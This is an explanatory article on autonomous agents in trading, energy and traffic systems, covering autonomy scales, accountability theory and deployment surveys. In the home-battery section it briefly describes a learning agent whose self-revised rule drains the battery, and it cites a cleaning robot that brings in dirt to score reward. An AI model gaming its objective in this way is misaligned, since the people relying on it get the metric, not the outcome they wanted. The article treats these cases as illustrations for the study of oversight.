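# Autonomous agents in markets, energy services and smart cities: what autonomy means for accountability and oversight

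## What an autonomous agent is and what it means to answer for one

An autonomous agent is a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of a goal, without a person directing each act. Examples include thermostats and the programs that place orders on stock exchanges, place bids for batteries in electricity markets, run the heating in homes, time traffic lights and drive taxis. Many of these systems act too fast or too often for a person to approve each step. When one of them does harm that nobody ordered, somebody has to explain what happened and put it right, and lawyers, engineers and philosophers disagree about who should do this.

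Part of the disagreement is over what the words mean. Researchers have argued about "agent" since the early 1990s, and the meaning of "accountability" is even less settled. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations alone, in which the reviewer counted 113 distinct conceptions of the term.

### Definitions of an agent

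In the 1990s "agent" became a popular label for software, but it was unclear how an agent differed from any other program. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) collected the definitions then in use and tested several against a deliberately ordinary example, a payroll program, which they thought a useful definition should exclude.

Brustoloni's 1991 definition, the oldest of the well-known ones, describes autonomous agents as systems capable of "autonomous, purposeful action in the real world". Brustoloni also required an agent to respond in good time to outside events. Franklin and Graesser took the words "real world" to exclude all software, a restriction that is hard to maintain now that programs trade securities with real money. In 1995, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab dropped the real-world requirement. She defined agents as systems that inhabit "some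 complex dynamic environment", sense and act autonomously in it, and thereby achieve the goals they were designed for. Franklin and Graesser were not sure that her definition excluded a payroll program.

The broadest definition comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence (1995), which defines an agent as anything that an observer can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, the parts it uses to do things. Franklin and Graesser objected that if input counts as sensing and output counts as acting, every program is an agent. This would not have troubled Russell and Norvig much, since they were willing to treat a clock as a "degenerate agent" that perceives nothing. They meant the notion to be "a tool for analyzing systems", not to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

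Franklin and Graesser's own definition has more conditions. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it senses later through its actions. The payroll program does not qualify because the payments it issues do not normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. A thermostat qualifies because it runs continuously, and switching on the heating warms the room and so changes its next reading. Franklin and Graesser knowingly included the thermostat at the lowest end of the range, with one or two senses and a single action.

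The thermostat also meets most of the other definitions. It has a sensor and an effector, which is enough for Russell and Norvig. *Intelligent agents* (Russell, Norvig and Roli), a set of teaching slides based on their book, lists thermostats beside humans and robots. A thermostat also acts in the real world for a purpose, as Brustoloni required. Brustoloni's classification includes "regulation agents", which react to each input and neither plan nor learn, and Franklin and Graesser suspected that this name came from the thermostat. The main doubt is whether a thermostat meets Maes's condition of a complex and dynamic environment, though a draughty house might qualify.

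The thermostat counts as an agent because these definitions require sensing, acting and a goal, and set no minimum for how much the system decides. Calling a machine an agent therefore does very little to settle who should answer for its conduct, which depends on how autonomous the machine is.

### The several meanings of autonomy

Russell and Norvig called a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. Suppose a clockmaker foresees that a customer will fly to Australia on a certain date and builds in a mechanism that resets the hands at the right moment. The clock then shows the right time, but the intelligence belongs to the clockmaker. Russell and Norvig noted in a footnote that "autonomous" had also come to mean "not under the immediate control of a human", and that they intended something stronger. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a 2026 review, reports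 that many writers on the governance of agents rely on a later wording of this stronger sense, under which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it depends on its designer's prior knowledge.

Other writers have kept to the everyday sense. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. The everyday and textbook senses can give opposite results. A trading program with fixed rules that runs all night unwatched has a great deal of autonomy by Feng and colleagues' definition and almost none by Russell and Norvig's. The results are reversed for a shopping program that learns its owner's tastes but waits for approval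 before every purchase.

Autonomy involves several separate questions: who sets the goal, who chooses the action to serve it, who carries out that action, whether the system changes its own behaviour in response to results, and who can stop it. A system can be highly autonomous in any one of these respects and much less so in the others. How much damage it can do is a separate matter. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which may run in the background for weeks without supervision and still have very little power to affect anything.

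The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but the definition includes no scale for those levels. Such scales come from engineers and researchers.

### Scales of autonomy

The first influential scale came from work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels of automation for that setting, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk. The main later refinement, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing the action. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic. A program that reads every price on an exchange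 and ranks the possible trades, but leaves a person to press the button, is highly automatic in the first three functions and manual in the last. The single ten-level scale could not record that difference well. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, which is easy to forget when a person's job shrinks from making decisions to approving them.

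Feng and colleagues define each level of their scale by the role that remains for the user, and each role comes with its own means of control.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but executes none without approval | Plan the work and direct it throughout |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan; take over any task at any time |
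| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and seeks the user's expertise and preferences | Give feedback, pause the work, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential act | Approve or reject; specify beforehand which acts need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Makes all decisions itself | Read the activity log; use an emergency off-switch |

Their central claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision. To illustrate this, they describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI), would work at each of the five levels. If they are right, a company cannot excuse an unsupervised agent by pointing to how capable the technology has become, because somebody chose to leave the supervision out. They propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which a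 given agent may operate, and that developers renew the certificate whenever the agent's specifications or surroundings change.

The scheme has two weaknesses. The "user" may be another AI system, so level 4 does not guarantee that a human approves anything. The proposed test also conflicts with the definition. An evaluator runs the agent without help, then increases user involvement until the agent reaches a set pass mark, and assigns the level based on how much help it needed. An agent that could succeed alone would be rated level 5 even if its designers had built it to consult its user at every step. This seems closer to a measure of capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

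Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of driving automation. It runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) dictates, to A.5, where it performs every task without oversight. A system at A.3 does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. A system at A.4 does everything alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard A.5 as undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and its aims are reliably in line with human wishes.

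They then add three more dimensions, because autonomy alone is a weak guide to risk. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that the agent affects the world only through people who act on its output. They compare a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. Goal complexity covers how far an agent can break an aim into parts and balance them and, at the top of the range, whether it can generate its own goals. Generality is the breadth of tasks an agent can handle.

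The result is a profile rather than a single grade. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to software tools, both receive A.3 for autonomy. AlphaGo can affect only a game and scores E.1 for efficacy, while the language model can operate a computer and scores E.3. A Waymo driverless car receives A.4 and E.4 but only G.2 for generality, because it only drives. The language model is long out of date, but the comparison still shows that two agents with the same autonomy can need very different supervision.

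Numbers from different scales are not interchangeable, so calling an agent "level 3" means little without naming the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, sorts scales by whether they measure the agent's performance of tasks, its role towards the user, or the user's role towards it. None of the scales described here measures learning separately, although learning is what Russell and Norvig meant by autonomy.

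### A home battery in four steps

An imaginary household illustrates these distinctions. The house has solar panels, a battery and an electricity tariff that changes through the day. The owner wants a lower bill. Software can help by charging the battery when power is cheap, and by using the stored power in the house or selling it to the grid when power is expensive.

At first the software only advises. Each evening it reads the next day's prices and the weather forecast, then sends a message advising the owner to charge between two and five in the morning and sell at six in the evening. The owner sets the timer or ignores the message. The owner still controls the goal, the choice, the act and the power to stop. This is level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale, and in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms the environment is mediated, because nothing happens unless a person does it.

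Next, the software prepares the schedule and runs it once the owner taps "approve". The owner still sets the goal and can veto the schedule, but no longer plans it or carries it out. The level of autonomy depends on which acts need approval. If every charge and sale needs a tap, the arrangement still resembles level 1, where the agent executes nothing without approval. If only unusual acts need one, such as selling the last fifth of the stored energy, it is level 4. People describe both as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an act before it takes effect, but at level 4 most acts never reach the person. After a hundred harmless prompts, an owner may tap without reading. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of level 4, along with how an agent can reliably tell which of its acts are consequential enough to raise.

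In the third step, the software trades all day and sends the owner a statement once a week. The owner controls the goal, the limits (such as a minimum reserve of charge) and the off-switch, but finds out about each act only afterwards. This is close to level 5, but an observer in Feng and colleagues' sense can intervene only through the emergency switch, while this owner can still raise the reserve. Efficacy has also increased, because the software now operates a physical device with no person in between. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, an agent of limited impact moves from E.2 to E.3 when its environment changes from mediated to physical.

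Finally, the software revises its own strategy. It compares what it earned on different days and changes its rule for when to sell. Suppose it finds that early evening pays best and begins to empty the battery by seven every night. This lowers the bill, as the owner asked, but the reserve is still at the manufacturer's setting of zero, so a power cut at eight leaves the house dark. The owner still controls the goal, the limits and the switch, but no longer controls the rule that connects the goal to the software's actions, and nobody else wrote that rule either. Russell and Norvig warned of this sort of problem when they wrote that "you often get what you ask for". Their example was a cleaning robot, scored on the dirt it collects, that brings in a load of dirt each morning so that it can clean it up.

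The owner's role stayed the same between the third step and the fourth, so nothing changed on the scale of user roles, but this is where the real gain in autonomy came in Russell and Norvig's sense. The difference would matter a good deal to anyone investigating the dark house.

### Accountability and its neighbours

Accountability means that one party must explain its conduct to another, which can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Cranefield and Oren give an early example from ancient Athens, where officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly and win a vote of confidence ten times a year, and where those who failed could face a jury trial and even exile or death.

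The modern version owes much to two scholars of public administration, Mark Bovens and Thomas Schillemans. As Cranefield and Oren report their work, Bovens and colleagues found a "minimal consensus" beneath the many definitions, and Schillemans spelled it out. Accountability means answering to those with a legitimate claim on one's work, it arises where one party performs tasks for another, it looks back at what has already happened, and it concerns behaviour and results. Schillemans divided the process into three phases:

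1. Information: the party that acted gives an account of its conduct.
2. Debate: the other party assesses the account, asks for more and puts questions, and the party that acted answers and defends itself.
3. Judgment: the other party reaches a conclusion and decides whether to impose a sanction, and which.

In the battery case, the owner might demand an account from the company that supplied the software. The company would produce the record of sales (information), explain why the software sold everything on a night with a storm warning (debate), and then perhaps pay compensation and change the default reserve (judgment). Accountability has purposes besides punishment. Bovens names three for public accountability: to monitor and control those in power, to prevent concentrations of power, and to make institutions learn. The new default is an example of learning, and it matters more than the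 compensation to the next household with the same battery.

Responsibility is a broader and looser term than accountability. It can mean a duty to perform a future task or a causal part in a past failure. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which someone who leaves a bus seat empty may be responsible for the marriage of the two people who then meet there, though nobody will call that person to account for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty. It can exist without much accountability, as when an insurer settles a claim and nobody explains what happened. A person can also be accountable without being liable, as when a committee questions a minister who has broken no law.

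Oversight means watching an agent and being able to correct or stop it before, during or after it acts. The owner with a weekly statement and an off-switch has oversight of the battery, but no right to an explanation from anybody. Publishing information is not accountability either. Jonathan Fox, whose work Cranefield and Oren also summarise, holds that a duty to answer questions creates soft accountability, and that hard accountability requires the ability to impose sanctions or provide compensation.

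### How autonomy strains each phase

Schillemans's phases presuppose a party that knows why it acted, can be questioned about it and has something to lose. A person or a company usually meets all three conditions, but when an autonomous agent acts, often no single party does.

The first difficulty is getting the information needed to explain what the agent did. The battery's owner can report the settings, and the developer can describe how the software learns, but the developer never decided that it should sell at seven. The log, if there is one, records what the software did and perhaps the prices it saw. If the software learned a rule by trial and error, there may be no stated reason for it. Cranefield and Oren point out that an agent has to decide, while it is working, what information to keep in case someone later asks for an account. If the designers did not provide for this, the explanation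 may be lost before anyone knows it is needed.

Debate needs somebody who can answer follow-up questions, which a log cannot do. An owner who only observed can answer for buying the battery and for very little else. The useful questions are for the developer about the learning method, the manufacturer about the default reserve, and the installer about what the owner was told. Each can answer truthfully about one part, but there may be no one who can defend the whole. This is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people or organisations each contributed a part. Cranefield and Oren are among those who want software to give accounts itself, but even a good account from the battery would not oblige the manufacturer to take part in the debate.

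Judgment raises the question of who can bear a consequence. Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy: putting the failure right, punishing those responsible, paying compensation, and making sure the failure does not happen again. Engineers can do a good deal to prevent a recurrence by changing the software. Punishment is more doubtful. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it might face a sanction, and a developer could write a penalty for an empty battery into the software's objective. The penalty might well change the software's later behaviour, but it would not compensate anyone for a battery that had already been left empty. Software has no licence that a regulator could withdraw and no money, so compensation has to come from a person or an organisation. Blame is a separate question. Some philosophers think that in certain cases nobody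 had enough control or foresight to deserve it, and they call this a responsibility gap.

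## What agents decide today in trading, electricity and city services

How often a responsibility gap could arise depends on how much the agents now in use decide for themselves. In markets, power systems and city streets, most make small decisions within an aim and limits set by a person or a company. The software chooses when to act and by how much, sometimes thousands of times a day. Many of the agents that move money and electricity are older and simpler than the language-model agents featured in much of the recent discussion. A language-model agent's decisions come from a large language model that can call tools and carry out several steps.

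### Selling shares

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 10,000 shares in one company. If it offered them all at once, it would run out of buyers at the current price and have to accept less for the rest. Brokers therefore use an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and spreads them over time. One common type trades in proportion to the market's volume. The trader enters the company's stock, the quantity and a participation rate. A rate of 10% means the fund's sales should make up a tenth of all the company's shares traded.

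The program then repeatedly checks how many shares other investors have traded, works out how many it should have sold by now, and sends an order for the shortfall. If others trade 1,800 shares in the first minute, it sells 200, a tenth of the 2,000 traded in total. If others trade 900 in the second minute, it sells 100, and if they trade 9,000 in the third, it sells 1,000. It finishes when 100,000 shares have traded, 90,000 of them by other investors, whether that takes twenty minutes or most of the day.

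The trader chooses what to sell, how much, and how fast relative to the market, and the program then sets the timing, size and often the price of each order. The basic rule ignores falling prices, so the program keeps selling through a collapse unless the trader has set a minimum price. One such program, set to sell at 9% of market trading volume, played a part in the US "flash crash" of May 2010.

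This is a fixed rule, with almost no autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense. Some banks have built versions that learn. The Financial Times reported in 2017 that JPMorgan was using a system called LOXM to execute orders in European shares. LOXM had learned from past and simulated trades through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that earned more reward. The client still chose what to buy or sell.

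### Bidding a battery

The owner of a large battery earns money from differences in electricity prices between hours. For example, a battery might store one megawatt-hour (MWh), about as much electricity as a British household uses in four months. Its bidding software forecasts a price of 20 euros per MWh at three in the morning and 80 euros at seven in the evening, so it buys 1 MWh for 20 euros in the morning. Charging and discharging waste a tenth of the energy. The remaining 0.9 MWh sells for 72 euros in the evening, which earns the owner 52 euros.

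Because of the losses, the stored electricity must sell for at least 20 ÷ 0.9, or about 22 euros per MWh, to recover the cost of charging. If the owner estimates that wear from each full cycle uses up 15 euros' worth of battery life, the profit falls to 37 euros and the break-even price rises to about 39 euros per MWh.

The decision is hard because the forecast is uncertain. Suppose the price at seven is 80 euros, as expected, but the software now estimates a 30% chance of 150 euros at eight and a 70% chance of 50. The expected price at eight is also 80, so on average waiting neither gains nor loses money. A cautious owner would sell at seven, while a gambler would wait. Someone has to tell the software how much risk to take or let it learn this from past earnings. An owner who never considers the question in effect chooses the supplier's default.

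A real bidder plans for the whole day at once, because energy sold at seven cannot be sold again at eight. It then has to turn the plan into bids that the market will accept. In Australia's National Electricity Market, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) matches supply and demand every five minutes. The owner of a generator or battery sets up to ten price bands the day before and can then move quantities between them until shortly before each five-minute interval. Each change, called a rebid, must include a brief reason. These reasons provide some of the information needed for accountability, but when software submits the rebid, it also supplies the reason.

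A bidder can be one of several kinds of program. The simplest has two fixed thresholds, such as "charge below 30 euros, sell above 70". A more elaborate one combines a price forecast learned from data with an optimisation written by programmers, so its predictions change with experience while the optimisation method stays fixed. A third kind learns its whole policy by reinforcement learning. Only the fixed-threshold program contains a rule that an investigator could read.

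### Timing a traffic light

A signal controller decides which direction gets a green light and for how long. Under "max-pressure" control, it gives green to the direction with the highest pressure, which is the number of cars queuing before the junction minus the number queuing after it. If 12 cars are waiting to travel north and 9 are queuing on the road beyond, the northbound pressure is 3. If 8 cars are waiting to travel east and 1 is queuing beyond the junction, the eastbound pressure is 7. The eastbound cars go first, although fewer are waiting, because the northbound cars would only join another queue.

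A few seconds later the controller counts again. Five eastbound cars have crossed, which leaves 3 waiting and 6 beyond, a pressure of minus 3. Two more northbound cars have arrived and three have left the road ahead, so 14 are now waiting and 6 are beyond, a pressure of 8, and the controller changes the light.

Pravin Varaiya, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed this method in *Max pressure control of a network of signalized intersections* (2013). His version also weights each queue by the share of drivers who turn each way, and multiplies the pressure by the rate at which cars can cross. He proved that max-pressure control can keep queues across a network from growing without limit whenever any way of timing the signals can, even though it needs information only from the roads next to each junction.

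The proof assumes that a road can hold a queue of any length, which no real street can. It also applies to the network as a whole and guarantees little to an individual driver. A single car on a side street produces a pressure of 1 and might wait a long time beside a busy main road. Engineers can cap the waiting time and set a minimum green time so that pedestrians can cross, but in doing so they choose whose time matters, and the controller applies that choice at every cycle.

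### Finance: many agents, little authority

The most detailed evidence on what financial firms let AI agents do comes from Britain. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, is the fourth in a series of surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The firms also reported how much authority they gave their agents.

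| What the agent does | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Supports decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carries out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acts with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Starts and carries out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm could report more than one kind of agent, so the rows overlap. The last row amounts to about two firms. That category has attracted the most attention, but it does not measure how many firms let software act without asking first. Nearly half the firms had agents that work within predefined rules, and such an agent may need no approval for any single act, as with the home battery whose owner received a weekly statement. The authority of these agents may be narrow, and the survey categories do not show how much damage one could do within its rules.

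Firms mostly used agents for office productivity and writing software. DIGIT reported that 16% used them to automate communication with customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% used or planned to use them to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, named JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not let AI decide trades on its own.

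A bank can truthfully report that no AI agent executes its trades even if ordinary algorithms execute a great many of them, so such a report does not mean that people place most orders by hand. The regulators asked about AI agents, and a program that follows trading volume by a fixed rule would probably not count as one. JPMorgan could also use a learning system like LOXM and still keep AI from deciding what to trade, because choosing a trade is separate from executing it.

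Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the 2026 survey's results describe only the participating firms, and that changes in the respondents and questions complicate comparison with the previous survey. That earlier survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 75% of firms used AI of some kind, compared with 86% in 2026. A count of firms also gives a small insurer the same weight as a global bank. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of AI systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material. Two firms with broadly autonomous agents could therefore matter a great deal or very little, depending on which firms they are.

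The survey also found that outside suppliers provided 53% of the highly material systems. For these third-party systems, Legal 500 reports, 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the third-party systems they used, according to 凤凰网. If such a system causes harm, the firm that deployed it may have to ask its supplier what happened before it can explain it to anyone else.

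### Why other surveys give higher figures

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covers far more countries. Its researchers surveyed 352 financial firms, along with AI vendors and regulators, between October 2025 and January 2026. They defined agentic AI as systems that pursue an objective in a series of steps, choosing tools, observing the results and revising their approach. By this definition, 29% of the firms were piloting agents and another 23% had gone further, for a total of 52%. The total was 57% among financial technology companies and 45% among traditional institutions.

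The Cambridge figure is lower than the British 80%, but the two figures measure different things. The British survey was conducted later, covered a single country and included several kinds of deployed agents, most of which support human decisions. The Cambridge sample has a relatively high share of small institutions, and firms keen on AI may have been more likely to respond. Both surveys rely on self-reported data.

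Trading was not among the most common uses of AI in the Cambridge survey either. About 40% of the firms that answered the question were piloting or using AI of any kind for trading and portfolio intelligence, compared with 79% for automating internal processes. That category includes analysis, so the share of firms that let AI trade is smaller still. The Cambridge researchers concluded that firms had concentrated their use of AI where the business case was established and "the risk of error is bounded".

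Surveys from companies and industry bodies tend to describe more independence. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (IT-Online, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. In the survey, 41% said their banks used agentic AI, and 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. SAS and Microsoft both sell AI software to banks, and the second figure is a forecast, so neither figure is evidence that banks have handed over decisions. The survey also found that 42% of banks had no defined "kill switch" for deactivating a model that crossed preset boundaries. Less flattering answers like this one are perhaps more credible because a vendor has less reason to want them, although SAS also sells tools for governing AI.

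The sharpest contrast with the British regulators' findings comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a computer security non-profit. In June 2026 it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reported. Together, these figures imply that about 58% of all firms had autonomous agents, nearly thirty times the share with broad autonomy in the British figures. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as autonomy, since an agent that files documents without approval has some autonomy but would fall far short of the regulators' top category.

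Regulators have treated the risk as growing but not yet large. In April 2026 the Bank of England judged that firms had not yet adopted agentic AI in a way that would present a systemic risk. By November its Financial Policy Committee was more concerned, writing in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that agents had become more sophisticated since July and that recent incidents illustrated how difficult they were to control, both individually and in groups.

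### Agents that spend their users' money

The surveys of firms do not cover agents that work for individuals. In October 2026 the FCA observed that AI agents can already search across financial products, manage payments and investments, and deal with other agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA was describing what the technology can do and gave no count of users. Legal 500 reports that several projects that have applied to the FCA's testing programmes are pilots of agentic payments, which suggests that part of this market is still experimental.

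Payment agents work within limits that the user sets in advance. A shopper might authorise an agent to spend up to 60 pounds on groceries at two named shops before Friday. The agent then compares prices, fills a basket and pays, but it must check with the shopper if the total reaches 65 pounds. In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard in which the user signs a digital "mandate" that states what the agent may buy and on what conditions. The seller and the payment company can check the purchase against this mandate.

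A signed mandate makes it easier to tell later whether the agent exceeded its authority, but it is less useful when the agent stays within its limits and makes a poor choice, such as buying £58 worth of food that the shopper cannot eat. The FCA plans to work with industry and AI laboratories on a framework for agents that will cover their identity, the authority users delegate to them, accountability and execution.

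A public contest in late 2025 let language models trade with much less supervision. A company called Nof1 ran the contest, Alpha Arena, and gave each of six models 10,000 dollars of real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. The models received market data and decided what to buy or sell, how much to borrow and when to close a position. When the contest ended after about two weeks, two models had made a profit and some of the others had lost more than half their money. Two weeks in one volatile market is far too short to measure skill, but the contest showed that a language model can make the whole trading decision, including the choice of trade, which the large banks leave to people.

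### Electricity: automatic batteries and cautious control rooms

Software has more freedom to act on its own in electricity markets than in banks. Owners of large batteries have a strong reason to automate, because prices change every few minutes and missing an evening peak can cost them a day's earnings. Tesla's Autobidder program forecasts prices, submits bids and operates the battery, and the owner of the Hornsdale Power Reserve in South Australia has used it. Tesla advertises Autobidder as a way to earn money from batteries autonomously, which is a fair description of how it works but doesn't show how well it performs.

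Market operators publish good figures on how much power batteries can supply. The California Independent System Operator, which runs that state's grid and wholesale market, reported that battery capacity on its system grew from about 500 megawatts in 2020 to more than 11,000 by the middle of 2024. These figures don't show how many bids a person looked at, so they can't be used to determine the level of autonomy.

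A virtual power plant is a group of small devices, such as home batteries, that one company operates as if they were a single power station. If 1,000 homes each have a battery that can deliver 5 kilowatts, the company can offer the market 5 megawatts. When the wholesale price rises, its software discharges the batteries but keeps back the reserve the company promised the households. Households usually agree to a contract once and do not approve each sale.

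AEMO tested such arrangements between 2019 and 2021. By the end of the trial, the participating companies had enrolled about 7,000 households with roughly 31 megawatts of capacity, a very small share of the tens of thousands of megawatts on the Australian system. The trial still showed that the batteries could respond to real emergencies. When a large coal-fired unit at Kogan Creek in Queensland failed in October 2019, the grid's frequency dropped, and home batteries in South Australia detected the change and supplied power at once. They followed a fixed rule that tied their output to the frequency, so they needed no instruction from a central program. Householders could not have approved the response in time.

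Evidence on smart thermostats is a reason to distrust suppliers' estimates of what home devices achieve. Nest, a Google company whose thermostat learns when people are at home, reported in 2015 that the device saved customers about 10 to 12% on heating and 15% on cooling. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp, List and colleagues, 2022) reports two field experiments that installed smart thermostats in randomly chosen California homes and found little evidence of any significant effect on energy use over 18 months. Usage records suggested that this was because residents overrode the efficient settings. The experiments did not cover every thermostat on the market, but random assignment is a much better test than comparing customers before and after they choose to buy one. The experiments also show that a person's power to override an agent can defeat the purpose of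 installing it.

The situation is different in the control rooms of electricity networks, because a wrong instruction could cut off a town's power. *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, an article from the German professional publisher Haufe, begins with the confusion over the word "agent". The German Energy Agency (dena) uses it in one of its guides for specialised software components that exchange information and cooperate under fixed rules. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) uses it for software built on a language model that can act without a person confirming each step. The article proposes looking instead at what a system is permitted to do, above all whether it can write data or only read it.

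In Germany, the Fraunhofer institute IOSB-AST has presented an "AI agent" for network control rooms. In the pilots it describes, the agent has read-only access and operates analysis tools with fixed programming, so it can inform an engineer but cannot open a switch. In a different German pilot, in the planning department of a local network operator, a language model reads documents such as scanned site plans. One part of the software requests missing documents by itself, and another copies details into the planning records, which staff then check. Although a control room sounds like a more dangerous place for an agent, the planning system has more power to change things.

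In 2020 the energy society of the VDE, Germany's association of electrical engineers, described six levels of autonomy for operating a network, from manual operation to full automation. The levels concern which decisions software may make and carry out itself in real-time control. Haufe suggests also asking who triggers a function and who approves it in planning departments, although the scale was not written for them. In the planning pilot, the steps after the model reads a document follow a fixed sequence. The pilot would reach the next stage of autonomy if the model chose and carried out the next step, within clear limits, without fresh approval.

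Haufe would decide how much independence to allow by asking what a step can change, how often it runs, whether someone can reverse it before it does harm, and whether a person can check the situation beforehand and the result afterwards. These tests favour starting with tasks like copying a date into a planning file rather than disconnecting a power line. Yet grids have long used protection relays, which disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second without human approval, because a person would be too slow to save the equipment. Engineers accept this because they can state and test the rule each relay follows in advance, which is not yet possible for a language model's choice of what to do next.

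### Traffic signals and who measured the benefits

Cities had traffic signals that respond to traffic long before they had driverless taxis. SCATS, developed in Sydney in the 1970s, and SCOOT, developed in Britain at about the same time, adjust the timing of lights using data from detectors in the road. Both follow rules that their designers wrote. Newer systems differ mainly in how they predict traffic and in whether they control the lights or only advise the people who do.

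Surtrac, a system from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, controls traffic lights. Each junction detects approaching vehicles, groups them into clusters and schedules the clusters to pass through with as little delay as possible. It sends its neighbours a forecast of the traffic it is about to release, which they include in their own schedules, and it recalculates every few seconds. No central computer sets the timings, and no person approves them. Surtrac plans by a fixed method, not a learned policy, so an engineer can in principle reconstruct why a light turned red.

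Smith, Barlow, Xie and colleagues (2013), in *Smart Urban Signal Networks*, tested Surtrac at nine junctions in the East Liberty district of Pittsburgh. They drove a set of routes under the existing signal timings and again under Surtrac. Travel times fell by more than 25% on average and waiting times by more than 40%, and they estimated that emissions fell by 21%. Measurements on real streets are better evidence than a simulation, but the people who took these had also built the system. They compared it with the city's existing timings, so the test does not show how much of the gain the city could have obtained more cheaply by updating its fixed timings.

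Google's Green Light has much less authority. It uses Google Maps driving data to model traffic through a junction and recommends changes to the signal timings. A city engineer decides whether to adopt them, which puts Green Light at level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale. In 2023, Google said that the system was in use at 70 junctions in 12 cities and that early figures indicated up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions at junctions. These are the best results, reported by Google about its own product, and a city deciding whether to adopt the system would need the average.

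The largest claims concern Hangzhou, where the technology company Alibaba introduced its City Brain in 2016. The system uses traffic-camera video and other data to estimate traffic across the city and adjust the signals, and it can turn lights green ahead of an ambulance. Alibaba reported that travel times in a pilot district fell by about 15% and that emergency vehicles reached their destinations in about half the time. Press accounts often add that Hangzhou went from fifth to 57th place among China's most congested cities. That ranking came from AutoNavi, a mapping company that Alibaba owns. Hangzhou also opened new metro lines during those years, and a city's rank can improve because traffic elsewhere gets worse, so the ranking is weak evidence of the signals' effect.

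Researchers have also trained signal controllers by reinforcement learning. *PressLight* (Wei, Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) based the agent's reward on the pressure at a junction, so the agent learned when to change the light instead of following the max-pressure rule directly. In simulations, where no real drivers could be delayed, it produced shorter journeys than the fixed rule. A city that installed such a controller could tell a driver what the system had been trained to reduce, but it might struggle to explain why a particular light had stayed red.

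## The view that whoever deploys an agent answers for it

The simplest of the main views about accountability is that the deployer, the person or organisation that puts an agent to use, answers for the result. A city that installs a learned signal controller may be unable to explain a particular red light, but on this view it is still accountable because it chose the controller, approved what the controller would try to reduce, and could have kept the old signals. The deployer has delegated a task, as an employer does, and for centuries courts have made employers pay for harm that employees did in the course of their work, including harm that no employer ordered.

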